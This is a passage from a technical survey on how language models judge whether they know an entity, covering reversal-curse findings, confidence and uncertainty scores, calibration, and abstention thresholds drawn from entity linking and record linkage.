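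Anthropic's usage policy applies to its customers. It forbids collecting or soliciting private information without permission, according to the copy of the *Anthropic Usage Policy* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents. Its examples include non-public contact details, health data and biometric data, including facial recognition. Anthropic has a separate document for the model itself, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), and a commentary from the University of Oxford lists privacy among the ethical standards in it. The constitution also states that Anthropic wants its model Claude to avoid deceptive actions, which would be hard to reconcile with pretending not to know a name.

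Tests can confuse refusals caused by missing knowledge with refusals made for safety or privacy. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, define a "knowledge refusal" as one that the model justifies by a lack of information or database access, not by safety concerns. They detect it by searching replies for typical phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information. This works if the model gives its real reason, but if it withholds a name for privacy and claims to have no information, the test counts a known person as unknown.

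### Three ways to label an entity as unknown

To test whether a model abstains when it should, researchers need entities labelled as known or unknown to it. One method is to ask the model for several attributes of each entity and count the correct answers. Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had two small Gemma 2 models complete statements about them. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

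Testing whether a model can recall an entity's attributes is an imperfect way to decide whether it knows the entity. The model can guess attributes of an entity it does not know, or fail on the chosen attributes of one it does know. Suppose a test asks for four attributes of an obscure player, and labels him known if the model gets two right and unknown if it gets none right. It discards him if the model gets only one right. A model that does not know the player might have an even chance of guessing his nationality and an even chance of guessing his position, but no chance with the other two attributes. If the guesses are independent, the test wrongly labels a quarter of such players known, labels another quarter unknown, and discards the remaining half. Discarding these cases makes the two groups cleaner, but it also removes the entities that are hardest for a model to judge. A method that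 separates the remaining entities well may therefore do worse on the questions that users ask.

How a test counts refusals also matters. Calderon and colleagues, who label single facts instead of entities, sample eight replies to each question and compute the grade

g = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct replies and i the number of incorrect ones. A model knows a fact if g exceeds 0.5 for all four questions about it. Replies such as "I don't know" count as neither correct nor incorrect. If a model declined seven times and answered correctly once, its grade would be 1 / (1 + 0) = 1, the same as for eight correct answers. This hardly affected their results, since fewer than 5 per cent of replies fell outside the two categories, but it could distort the labels for a model that abstains often.

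Another method is to look for names that do not occur in a large body of text. *PhantomBench* combines parts of real names and keeps only the results with no exact match, in any of four capitalisations, in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). This is the most direct way to obtain invented entities in large numbers. However, a name without a match may still belong to something real that is missing from Dolma or that appeared after the collection ended in 2023. An exact search also misses real things that appear in Dolma under a slightly different name. Dolma is the training text of one of the tested models, OLMo-7B, but the others were trained on different collections, which may contain names that Dolma lacks.

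Researchers would make the opposite error if they took a match as proof that a model knows the entity. The name "Peter Blackburn" has matches because other people share it, whether or not the text contains anything about the journalist. The method is especially hard to apply to people, because almost any plausible first name and surname will belong to someone. This may be why *PhantomBench* includes festivals, elections, creative works and places, but no people.

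A third method uses dates. Ferrando and colleagues checked their results on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training text ends, which they give as August 2024. The training text cannot include reviews of a song that had not been released, but it may include the title, since songs reuse old titles and common phrases. The researchers acknowledge this possible overlap. People, places and organisations raise a further problem, because they usually exist before they become newsworthy. A politician who first wins office after the cutoff may have appeared in local news for years. Some events are also known in advance. For example, training text that ends in 2024 can include the location of the 2028 Summer Olympics. The labels may also be wrong for a newer model, whose training text may cover all 283 songs.

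Checking for absence from a corpus works best for invented entities, and checking dates works best for new ones. Of the three methods, only attribute counting tests what a particular model can recall about real, older entities, but it does not show why a model fails. The training text may never have mentioned the entity, or the model may have encoded the facts but failed to retrieve them.

### Facts that a model has but does not recall

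Failed retrieval needs its own label because a model may be able to overcome it. Calderon and colleagues found that such failures mostly affect obscure subjects. They compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages in their sample with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the rare ones. When it had to answer at once, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. A model that immediately says "I don't know" about an obscure town may still have encoded the answer.

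Reasoning before answering helped models built to reason recover 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found that reasoning gives models access to answers that are otherwise practically out of reach, even for simple questions that need no logical steps. But they found that when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. This risk could be greater with unknown entities, since the model has no true facts about them to recall.

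Even a reasoning model may not recall as much as it could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four such models on general-knowledge questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. It found that the models do not, by default, reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that further training can improve this reasoning. A person can therefore be unknown to a model under some settings only. A label should record whether the model could reason before answering, and for how long.

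### The reversal curse

Retrieval can also depend on the direction of the question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this with invented people, so that they knew exactly what the model had read about each one. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, further training on facts such as Daphne Barrington being the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description for 30 people and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that facts can be reversed.

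The table shows how often the largest version of GPT-3 gave exactly the right answer to new questions.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model could often say who Daphne Barrington was, but it could not name her when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time". When tested in the same order as its training text, it reproduced 96.7 per cent of names but only 50 per cent of descriptions, partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In reverse order, it gave the correct name no detectably higher probability than a random name from the training set, so a lower confidence threshold would not have helped.

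Berglund and colleagues found the same pattern with other model sizes, with Meta's Llama-1 and with more training data. A model can infer that B is A when "A is B" is in the prompt, so linkers that put descriptions of the candidates there largely avoid the problem.

For real people the evidence is less direct, because the researchers did not know what the models had read. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it could name a parent 79 per cent of the time. They then took the resulting 1,573 pairs of parent and child and asked for the child. GPT-4 named the child only 33 per cent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Some of these failures may have been refusals, since OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information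 about individuals. But privacy training cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

This example also shows that including a person's name in a question is not always enough to retrieve what a model has encoded about them. The question about Pfeiffer's son contains her full name, but the training data probably mentioned her mostly in sentences that begin with her son's name. A test based on questions about her attributes might label her unknown, although the model has encoded at least one fact about her.

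Later work traced much of the reversal curse to how models learn. Most language models learn to predict the next word from the words before it, so a sentence that begins with a name doesn't train them to produce that name from what follows. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) changed Llama's training objective and gained about 70 percentage points on one reversal task. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also greatly improved reversal by training models on text in both normal and reversed order, while keeping names intact. They attribute the curse's persistence, even in models trained on trillions of words, to Zipf's law, the tendency of a few items to account for most occurrences. Famous facts appear often enough to occur in both orders, but a fact about an obscure person may appear in only one.

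Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, confirmed that ordinary next-word training gives almost no correct reversals on four sets of novel facts. They also trained the models to fill in hidden parts of the text. On facts about fictional celebrities, this raised accuracy to 86.4 per cent for BERT, an older type of model that reads text in both directions, and to 45 per cent for Gemma 3, a more typical language model. Accuracy fell to zero when the training never required the models to predict the first name in the fact. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries, since the internal patterns for a fact and its reverse were far apart.

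By contrast, Calderon and colleagues found only a small gap between direct and reverse questions in GPT-5. This is probably because many facts from Wikipedia appear on the web in both orders, whereas the experiments with invented people used only one. If so, the gap may be larger for people whom hardly anyone has written about.

A model that fails to reverse a statement has not always made an error. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". "Peter Blackburn is a journalist" does not make Peter Blackburn the answer to "Which journalist reported from Brussels?", because many others did too. A fair test of the reverse direction needs descriptions that fit only one entity and its own labels for which entities the model knows.

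## What a language model's confidence in a name measures

A linker such as BLINK scores the politician Peter Blackburn by comparing the report from Brussels with a description of him. A language model that answers from its training has no such description to compare with the question. Its confidence can instead be estimated from the probability of the name it writes, how often its repeated answers agree, the confidence it states when asked, or the output of a small classifier applied to its internal activations. None of these measures how well a person fits the question, and all of them can be high when the model has no information about the person.

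Researchers often compare such scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect score has 1. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so the comparison needs no threshold.

### The probability of a name

A language model writes a name token by token, and it gives every possible next token a probability. If the answer a to a question q has the tokens a₁ to a_L, the probability of the whole string is the product

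P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(a_L | q, a₁, …, a_L₋₁).

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes this product of probabilities as a conventional confidence score. It takes almost no extra computation because the model already produces the probabilities, but some commercial services do not reveal them. If the model reasons before it answers, the probabilities also depend on the reasoning. Once the model has settled on a name in its reasoning, it usually gives that name a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was poor.

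The product of the token probabilities is lower for long names than for short ones, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead. This can hide a guess at the start of a name. Suppose a model gives the first token of a four-token name a probability of 0.1 and each later token 0.95, because the beginning leaves few ways to finish the name. The product is 0.086, so the model would write this name about 9% of the time, but the geometric mean is 0.54.

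Neither version measures confidence in a person, because a person's name can be spelled several ways and shared by many people. In one invented example, a user asks who founded a school, and the model has learned the answer from sources that transliterate the founder's name differently. It gives "Yusuf Karimov" a probability of 0.3, "Yusup Karimov" 0.2 and "Jusuf Karimow" 0.1, and divides the other 0.4 equally among four other people. In a second invented example, the user asks for the surname of the first postmaster of a village about which the model has no information. It gives "Smith" 0.5 and five other surnames 0.1 each.

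| | Founder | Postmaster |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | Answer | Abstain |
| Most probable string | "Yusuf Karimov", 0.3 | "Smith", 0.5 |
| Decision with a threshold of 0.4 | Abstain | Answer |
| Probability after adding up spellings | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Decision with a threshold of 0.4 | Answer | Answer |

A threshold of 0.4 on strings gets both cases wrong. Adding up the spellings corrects the first:

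P(person | q) = Σ P(a | q), where the sum runs over all strings a that name the person.

It does not help with the second. The 0.5 for "Smith" mostly reflects how common the surname is, and would be about the same for the postmaster of any similar village. A linker with a good enough knowledge base avoids both problems. The three spellings are aliases of one entry, which gets one score. Each Smith with an entry gets a separate score, and none of their descriptions mentions the village.

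Models also tend to choose famous names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that when "None of the above" was the right answer to a multiple-choice question, models chose it 11 per cent of the time and the most popular entity 34 per cent of the time. Over all its question types, models were right in 45 per cent of cases when they picked an option of low popularity and 3 per cent when they picked a highly popular one, yet their average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. A test with many popular wrong options will exaggerate the fall in accuracy, but a useful confidence score should have fallen too.

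### Agreement among repeated answers

Nobody can list every string that names a person, so in practice researchers estimate the sum by sampling. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, have a model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. A second, smaller model then sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. Semantic entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over these groups:

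SE(q) = −Σ P(c | q) log P(c | q),

where c runs over the groups. It is 0 if every answer means the same, and it grows as the answers diverge.

In the invented example, the entropy over strings, using natural logarithms, is 1.83 for the founder and 1.50 for the postmaster, so the model looks less certain about the founder even though its answer for the postmaster is a guess. Grouping the spellings lowers the founder's entropy to 1.23 and puts the two cases in the right order. But if "Smith" had a probability of 0.8 and two other surnames had 0.1 each, the postmaster's entropy would be only 0.64, and the model would again look more certain about the postmaster.

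The grouping model can also make mistakes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, show a case where it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", which made a correct answer look uncertain. It could separate "Blackburn" from "Peter Blackburn" in the same way. It is harder to prevent a wrong answer from looking certain, because ten replies of "John Williams" form a single group even if the language model has mixed up the conductor and the wrestler.

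This method requires a lot of computation. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten extra answers per question, which can require up to 45 comparisons between pairs, although each comparison takes little computation. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. The researchers also tested it on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little else written about them online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Semantic entropy identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

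Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they acknowledge that it misses errors a model makes consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues examined those errors in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), calling an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's wrong first choice. On such errors in trivia and science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 for four models, where 0.5 is chance. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Sampling may therefore miss a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

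Asking a model the same question several times can reveal that it doesn't know who founded an organisation, because it may invent a different name each time. The method fails if the model always falls back on the same famous or common name.

### Confidence stated in words

We can also ask the model how sure it is. An early method, which later papers credit to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), is P(True). The prompt gives the model the question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True" as the next token. Other researchers ask the model to state a number. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) use one prompt to ask for the model's best guess and the probability that it is correct, while *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) asks for the probability in a second prompt. A stated number takes only a few extra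 tokens, and any chatbot can provide one.

Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, using five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. The result depended on what text preceded the answer when they computed this token score. The same answers had an average token score of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. The token score's AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence.

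They then replaced the models' answers with others and had the models state only the probability. The models gave a correct answer a probability only 0.056 higher than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. Answers borrowed from unrelated questions received 0.183 on average. This suggests that the stated probability depends more on whether an answer is the right kind of thing than on whether it is correct. Asked who founded the school, a model might doubt the name of a river but be almost as confident in the wrong educator as in the right one.

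Spelling also affects confidence. On trivia questions, models gave the standard form of a right answer 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative form listed in the data set. The models' own correct answers matched the standard form 77 per cent of the time and the alternative 18 per cent, so their confidence may have partly reflected how familiar the wording was. If so, a model would have too little confidence in a correct name with an unusual spelling.

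Verbal hedging is no more reliable. *What's in a Name?* (2026) tested three models on invented drug names. When the models treated such a drug as real, 66 to 98 per cent of their replies expressed no uncertainty. Drug names may be an especially hard case, because their endings often indicate what a drug does, which helps a model write something plausible. Surnames and place names give weaker hints, about nationality or language.

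*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) offers a closer parallel to NIL. It compared models' stated confidence in their recommendations with whether the recommended items were in a catalogue. On Amazon data, the catalogue contained 52.1 per cent of Mistral's recommendations to users looking for popular items, but only 28.2 per cent of its recommendations to users looking for the least popular ones. Claude's share fell from 50 to 40 per cent. Both models' average stated confidence was essentially unchanged. Withholding recommendations with low stated confidence reduced the share of missing items by a median of only 0.02 percentage points. An item may exist and still be missing from one shop's catalogue, so a model that has not seen the catalogue can't be expected to know whether the item is in it. The same is true of a language model asked to predict whether a person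 has an entry in a particular knowledge base.

### Probes of internal activations

While a model processes text, each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned weights, and σ is the same sigmoid function that BLINK uses. A probe learns whatever distinguishes right from wrong answers in its training examples.

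Researchers have placed probes at different points. Zhang and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the answer, when the answer is already complete. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, read them while the model is writing, and score a name by the highest value on any of its tokens. Their probe adds almost no computation when the model is in use, but labelling the training data takes most of the effort. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark each name, date or citation in long answers as supported or not, and trained their main probes on about 25,000 labelled answers. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84 per cent of a sample of 50.

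Obeso et al. and Tan et al. both tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so their AUROC scores in the table can be roughly compared.

| Score | Names and other details in long answers (Obeso and colleagues) | Trivia answers (Obeso and colleagues) | Trivia, varying errors (Tan and colleagues) | Trivia, self-consistent errors (Tan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
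| P(True) | – | – | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

For short answers whose errors vary, the probe is barely better than semantic entropy. Its advantage is large for long answers and for self-consistent errors, though Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each type of error, which is impossible in normal use. When they trained the probe on science questions and tested it on trivia, its AUROC on self-consistent errors fell from 0.79 to 0.74. In older experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, a probe did much worse than semantic entropy (0.687 against 0.790), especially on unfamiliar types of question. The newer probes probably benefit from more suitable training examples and a better-chosen layer.

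A probe can be confident in a wrong name for several reasons. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes mainly to detect invented details, but they note that many errors instead connect real things wrongly. If a model attributes the journalist's report to the Victorian politician, the link is false, but "Peter Blackburn" is a real name and the probe may not flag it as invented. The probes also detected invented details in other models' answers nearly as well as in answers from the model they were trained on, so they seem to respond largely to general signs of fabrication and less to what a particular model has encoded.

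Even the better probes make many errors. When the threshold was set so that the simple probe wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the supported details in Llama 3.1's long answers, it found 59 per cent of the unsupported ones. In a test on SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions, substantially reducing the wrong answers also removed about half of the right ones.

Tan and colleagues improved detection by passing the first model's answer to a second model and applying another probe to the second model's activations. Models rarely share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made one. The second probe raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1's self-consistent trivia errors from 0.79 to 0.85. The benefit may be smaller for unknown people if both models default to the same common surname.

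Internal signals seem to remain useful for less famous people. *SpanUQ* (2026), which also estimates uncertainty from activations, had an AUROC of 0.937 on biographies of people whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 10,000 views a month, less than two points below its result for more famous people. But someone whose page gets 5,000 views a month is far better known than a journalist without a page, so the result is weak evidence about truly unknown entities.

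### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

A score that is available before the model writes anything would let it abstain without first producing a name. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, a study from September 2026, compute one from the model's logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into token probabilities. They collected 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and treated all other tokens as the beginning of an answer. If A is the abstaining set, C the answering set and z_t the logit of token t, the margin is

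Δ = max z_t over C − max z_t over A.

The model leans towards answering if Δ is zero or more and towards abstaining if Δ is negative. In one example, Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters had a Δ of 3.25 on a question without an answer, so the best answering token was about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining token.

This is the closest counterpart to a linker that scores NIL as one of its candidates. The abstaining side has its own score, which changes with the question, but the answering side's score covers any reply. A model may be almost certain to begin with "The" even when its probability is spread across many possible names, so the margin between the two scores measures how strongly the model favours answering over abstaining, not its confidence in a particular person.

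The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three data sets. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable items with an AUROC between 0.640 and 0.913, and its sign matched the model's full reply in 97.6 per cent of cases. Yet the margin favoured answering for an average of 27 per cent of unanswerable items, ranging from 11 per cent for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41 per cent for the smallest Gemma 3. The models therefore had information about unanswerability that their replies did not fully reflect.

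To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into contributions from the parts of the network:

Δ = κ + Σ v_k,

where v_k is the contribution of part k and κ collects a few constant terms. They then learned a dial between 0 and 1 for each promising part, and pushed all the dials first towards 1 and then towards 0. Parts that resisted the pressure made up the circuit, a median of 5.2 per cent of each model. The parts that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Strengthening the abstaining parts made models abstain more, but even extreme amplification did not stop them from answering some unanswerable questions.

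A small network that takes the contributions of these parts as separate inputs made better decisions than the sign of the margin. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points, from 69.2 to 81.4 per cent, and the share of answerable questions on which the models abstained fell from 32 to 12.7 per cent. Some of the gain may come from the threshold, which the researchers fitted for the network but fixed at zero for the margin. However, AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, also improved, from 0.782 to 0.864. On two unfamiliar data sets, accuracy rose by less, 6.9 points.

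Semantic entropy did badly in the same comparison, with an average AUROC of 0.53. This is probably because semantic entropy measures how consistent the replies are, so it is as low for a model that replies "I cannot tell" ten times as for one that gives the same name ten times.

None of the data sets isolates unknown names. One contains questions that nobody can answer, such as unsolved problems and future events. The other two supply a text that lacks the necessary information. The question of when the journalist Peter Blackburn was born is different, because it has an answer that the model doesn't know. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly leave out wrong answers to answerable questions. Their circuit may also respond to unknown names, but they did not test this. A signal before the first token could also reflect whether the model recognises the name in the question, which is different from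 knowing the requested fact.

### How later training changes calibration

AUROC measures only whether a score ranks answers correctly, whereas calibration depends on the score's actual values. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested the calibration of a confidence score based on meaning. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using datasets that included trivia questions and SimpleQA.

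Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered at once, whatever their size. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the training objective. A model that puts 70 per cent of its probability on answers that are right only 60 per cent of the time would predict its training text better if it moved some probability away from those answers, so training tends to remove the discrepancy. Training can do this only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

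Chatbots go through further training, which often breaks this calibration, typically by making the model overconfident. In Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a version that then learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies was much worse, which suggests that preference training is the cause. Imitation keeps the objective of predicting text, whereas preference training rewards the preferred reply without penalising excess confidence in the same way. If a base model gives a name for the school's founder a probability of 0.6 and is right about 60 per cent of the time at that level, a chatbot built from it might give the same name 0.9 and be right no more often.

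Reasoning before answering can also worsen calibration, although in these experiments it did so mostly in mathematics. When a model reasons to recall obscure facts, it may find more right answers, but the share of samples that agree may become a less reliable estimate of whether those answers are right.

Even a well-calibrated model can be overconfident about people it doesn't know, because calibration is an average over a set of questions. For example, a model might answer 100 questions with a confidence of 0.5. Eighty are about people it knows something about, and it gets 48 of them right. The other twenty are about people it knows nothing about, and it gets two right by guessing common names. Its calibration is perfect because 50 of the 100 answers are right, but it is right about only one in ten of the unknown people. A calibration test would not reveal this overconfidence unless it separated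 known from unknown people.

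## Where to set the threshold, and why one setting does not transfer

Once a model has a confidence score, its developers have to decide how high the score must be before the model answers. The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how many questions are about unknown entities. An entity linker usually processes one kind of text for one purpose, so its developers can estimate both. A general chatbot gets questions about film stars, villages and the user's neighbours, and a mistake about a neighbour can do far more harm than one about a film.

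### The cost of a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p).

Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this is 0 or more, which means p ≥ L / (1 + L). If we call the right-hand side t, then

answer only if p ≥ t, where t = L / (1 + L) and L = t / (1 − t).

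Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this kind of rule to Chow (1970). The table applies the rule to three thresholds and gives the expected score for answering in the last three columns.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 60 per cent likely to be right about who founded a school should name the founder if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if a wrong answer does three times as much harm.

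We can reward abstention instead of penalising errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This leads to the same decisions as penalising errors. If these three outcomes are worth r, a and w, the threshold is (a − w) / (r − w), which rises when abstaining becomes more useful. For example, "I don't know, but the parish archive may have a record" might be worth 0.2 points instead of 0. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the threshold would rise from 0.75 to 0.8.

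The rule requires the actual probability that an answer is right, which a confidence score may not match. For example, the well-calibrated model described earlier assigns a confidence of 0.5 to all 100 answers, but it gets 48 of 80 right about people it has some information about and 2 of 20 right about the others. With a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, it answers every question. It gains 48 − 32 = 16 points on the first group and loses 18 − 2 = 16 on the second, so it scores zero, the same as a model that always abstains.

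### A middle band for review

Before entity linking existed, statisticians faced a similar decision in record linkage, the task of finding records in different files that describe the same person. In *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), Fellegi and Sunter score each pair of records by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed agreement if the records match divided by its probability if they don't. Pairs above an upper threshold count as matches, pairs below a lower one count as non-matches, and a clerk reviews the rest. Fellegi and Sunter showed that, for given limits on false matches and missed matches, this rule sends the fewest pairs to review.

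Suppose two files each describe the same 1,000 people, so the odds that a random pair of records matches are 1 to 999. Matching records have the same surname 90 per cent of the time. If 1 in 5,000 unrelated records has the surname Blackburn, two records with that surname have a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.0002 = 4,500. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives a probability of 0.82 that they match. If 1 in 100 unrelated records has the surname Smith, the ratio is only 90 and the probability is 0.08. If the birth years also agree, and this multiplies the odds by 47.5, the probability rises to 0.995 for the Blackburns and 0.81 for the Smiths, assuming birth year and surname are independent.

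Adding review to the cost rule also produces two thresholds. Suppose a reviewer always finds out whether the proposed link is right, and each review subtracts c points from the score. The expected score with review is p − c, because the link earns its point only if it is right. Review beats abstention when p > c, and it beats linking without review when p < 1 − c/L. If c is 0.3 and L is 3, the program should decline below 0.3, link above 0.9 and ask for review in between. The Smiths with only a surname in common are then declared a non-match, the Blackburns with the same birth year are declared a match, and the other two pairs go to the clerk. If c is greater than t, the middle band disappears and only the single threshold t remains.

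A language model has several possible counterparts to the clerk. A question such as "Do you mean the bishop or the badminton player?" works well when the model is unsure whom the user means, because the user usually knows. It doesn't help when the model is unsure who founded a school, because the user doesn't know either. A web search is closer to a review in that case. A hedged answer, such as "It may have been Yusuf Karimov, but I'm not sure", leaves the review to the user and is safe only if the user checks. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) examines another middle option, a less specific answer, such as giving only the decade when the model is unsure of the exact year.

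### The same linker on two collections

Even if the harm from each kind of error stays the same, a change in the NIL share, the proportion of mentions whose entity has no entry, can make a linker's NIL outputs much less reliable. Suppose a linker correctly links 90 per cent of mentions whose entity has an entry and returns NIL for the other 10 per cent. When the entity has no entry, it correctly returns NIL for 80 per cent of mentions and falsely links the other 20 per cent. The table applies these invented error rates to 1,000 mentions, using the NIL shares of two real collections, the NewsEye newspapers and the AJMC classical commentaries.

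| | NewsEye (43.4% NIL) | AJMC (2.41% NIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions without an entry | 434 | 24 |
| – correct NIL outputs | 347 | 19 |
| – false links | 87 | 5 |
| Mentions with an entry | 566 | 976 |
| – correct links | 509 | 878 |
| – false NILs | 57 | 98 |
| Share of NIL outputs that are right | 86% | 16% |
| Share of links that are right | 85% | 99% |

If b is the base rate, the share of NIL outputs that are right is

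0.8b / (0.8b + 0.1(1 − b)).

In the commentaries, so many mentions have an entry that the 10 per cent of them the linker wrongly rejects outnumber all the true NIL cases. The linker's NIL outputs are therefore much more reliable in the newspapers than in the commentaries.

Santini and colleagues attribute their linker's low NIL scores on AJMC (F1 of 0.129 to 0.167) to the small share of NIL mentions. This explains the linker's low precision well. If the NIL share is the same in each of the three languages, their figures imply that the linker wrongly rejected only 5 to 9 per cent of the mentions with an entry, but these wrong rejections still far outnumbered the correct ones.

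The linker found only 22 to 43 per cent of the true NIL cases, which the base rate does not directly explain. With a recall of 80 per cent, as in the example, F1 would have been 0.27. One possible reason for the low recall is that the best version on AJMC used a single combined prompt, which tends to make models pick a candidate.

The base rate also changes what a given score means. Suppose, for simplicity, that the best candidate is right whenever the entity has an entry. Suppose also that scores for mentions with an entry are distributed the same way in both collections, as are scores for mentions without one. Before we see the score, the odds that an entity has an entry are about 40 to 1 in the commentaries and 1.3 to 1 in the newspapers. A score that makes a link 75 per cent likely to be right in the commentaries therefore makes it only 9 per cent likely in the newspapers. With a penalty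 of 3, a threshold at that score would be right for the commentaries but far too low for the newspapers.

### Unknown base rates and unequal costs

A linker's developers can correct for this by labelling a sample of the texts they want to process and choosing the threshold that works best on it. Santini and colleagues set a separate threshold for each collection and language when deciding which mentions could skip the language model. These thresholds, all on the same scale, ranged from 17.92 for French commentaries to 21.5 for German ones. The developers can also decide once how many false links they will accept in their catalogue.

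The developers of a general assistant can label a sample of users' questions too, but the sample soon becomes outdated because the mix of names the model knows and doesn't know changes when the company adds users in a new country or releases a model that knows more. The mix also varies between users, since a genealogist may ask mostly about people the model has never seen and a student may ask mostly about prime ministers. Users rarely report whether an answer was right, and someone who asks who founded a school may never notice that the name is wrong.

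The harm done by a wrong answer varies just as much. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the expansion of an acronym is less harmful than inventing a lift's capacity limit, and that an overestimate on a capacity sign is worse than a small mistake in helping a student study. They note that OpenAI gives only a ranking, in which a right answer is better than none and no answer is better than a wrong one. That ranking implies that L is greater than 0, which is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1.

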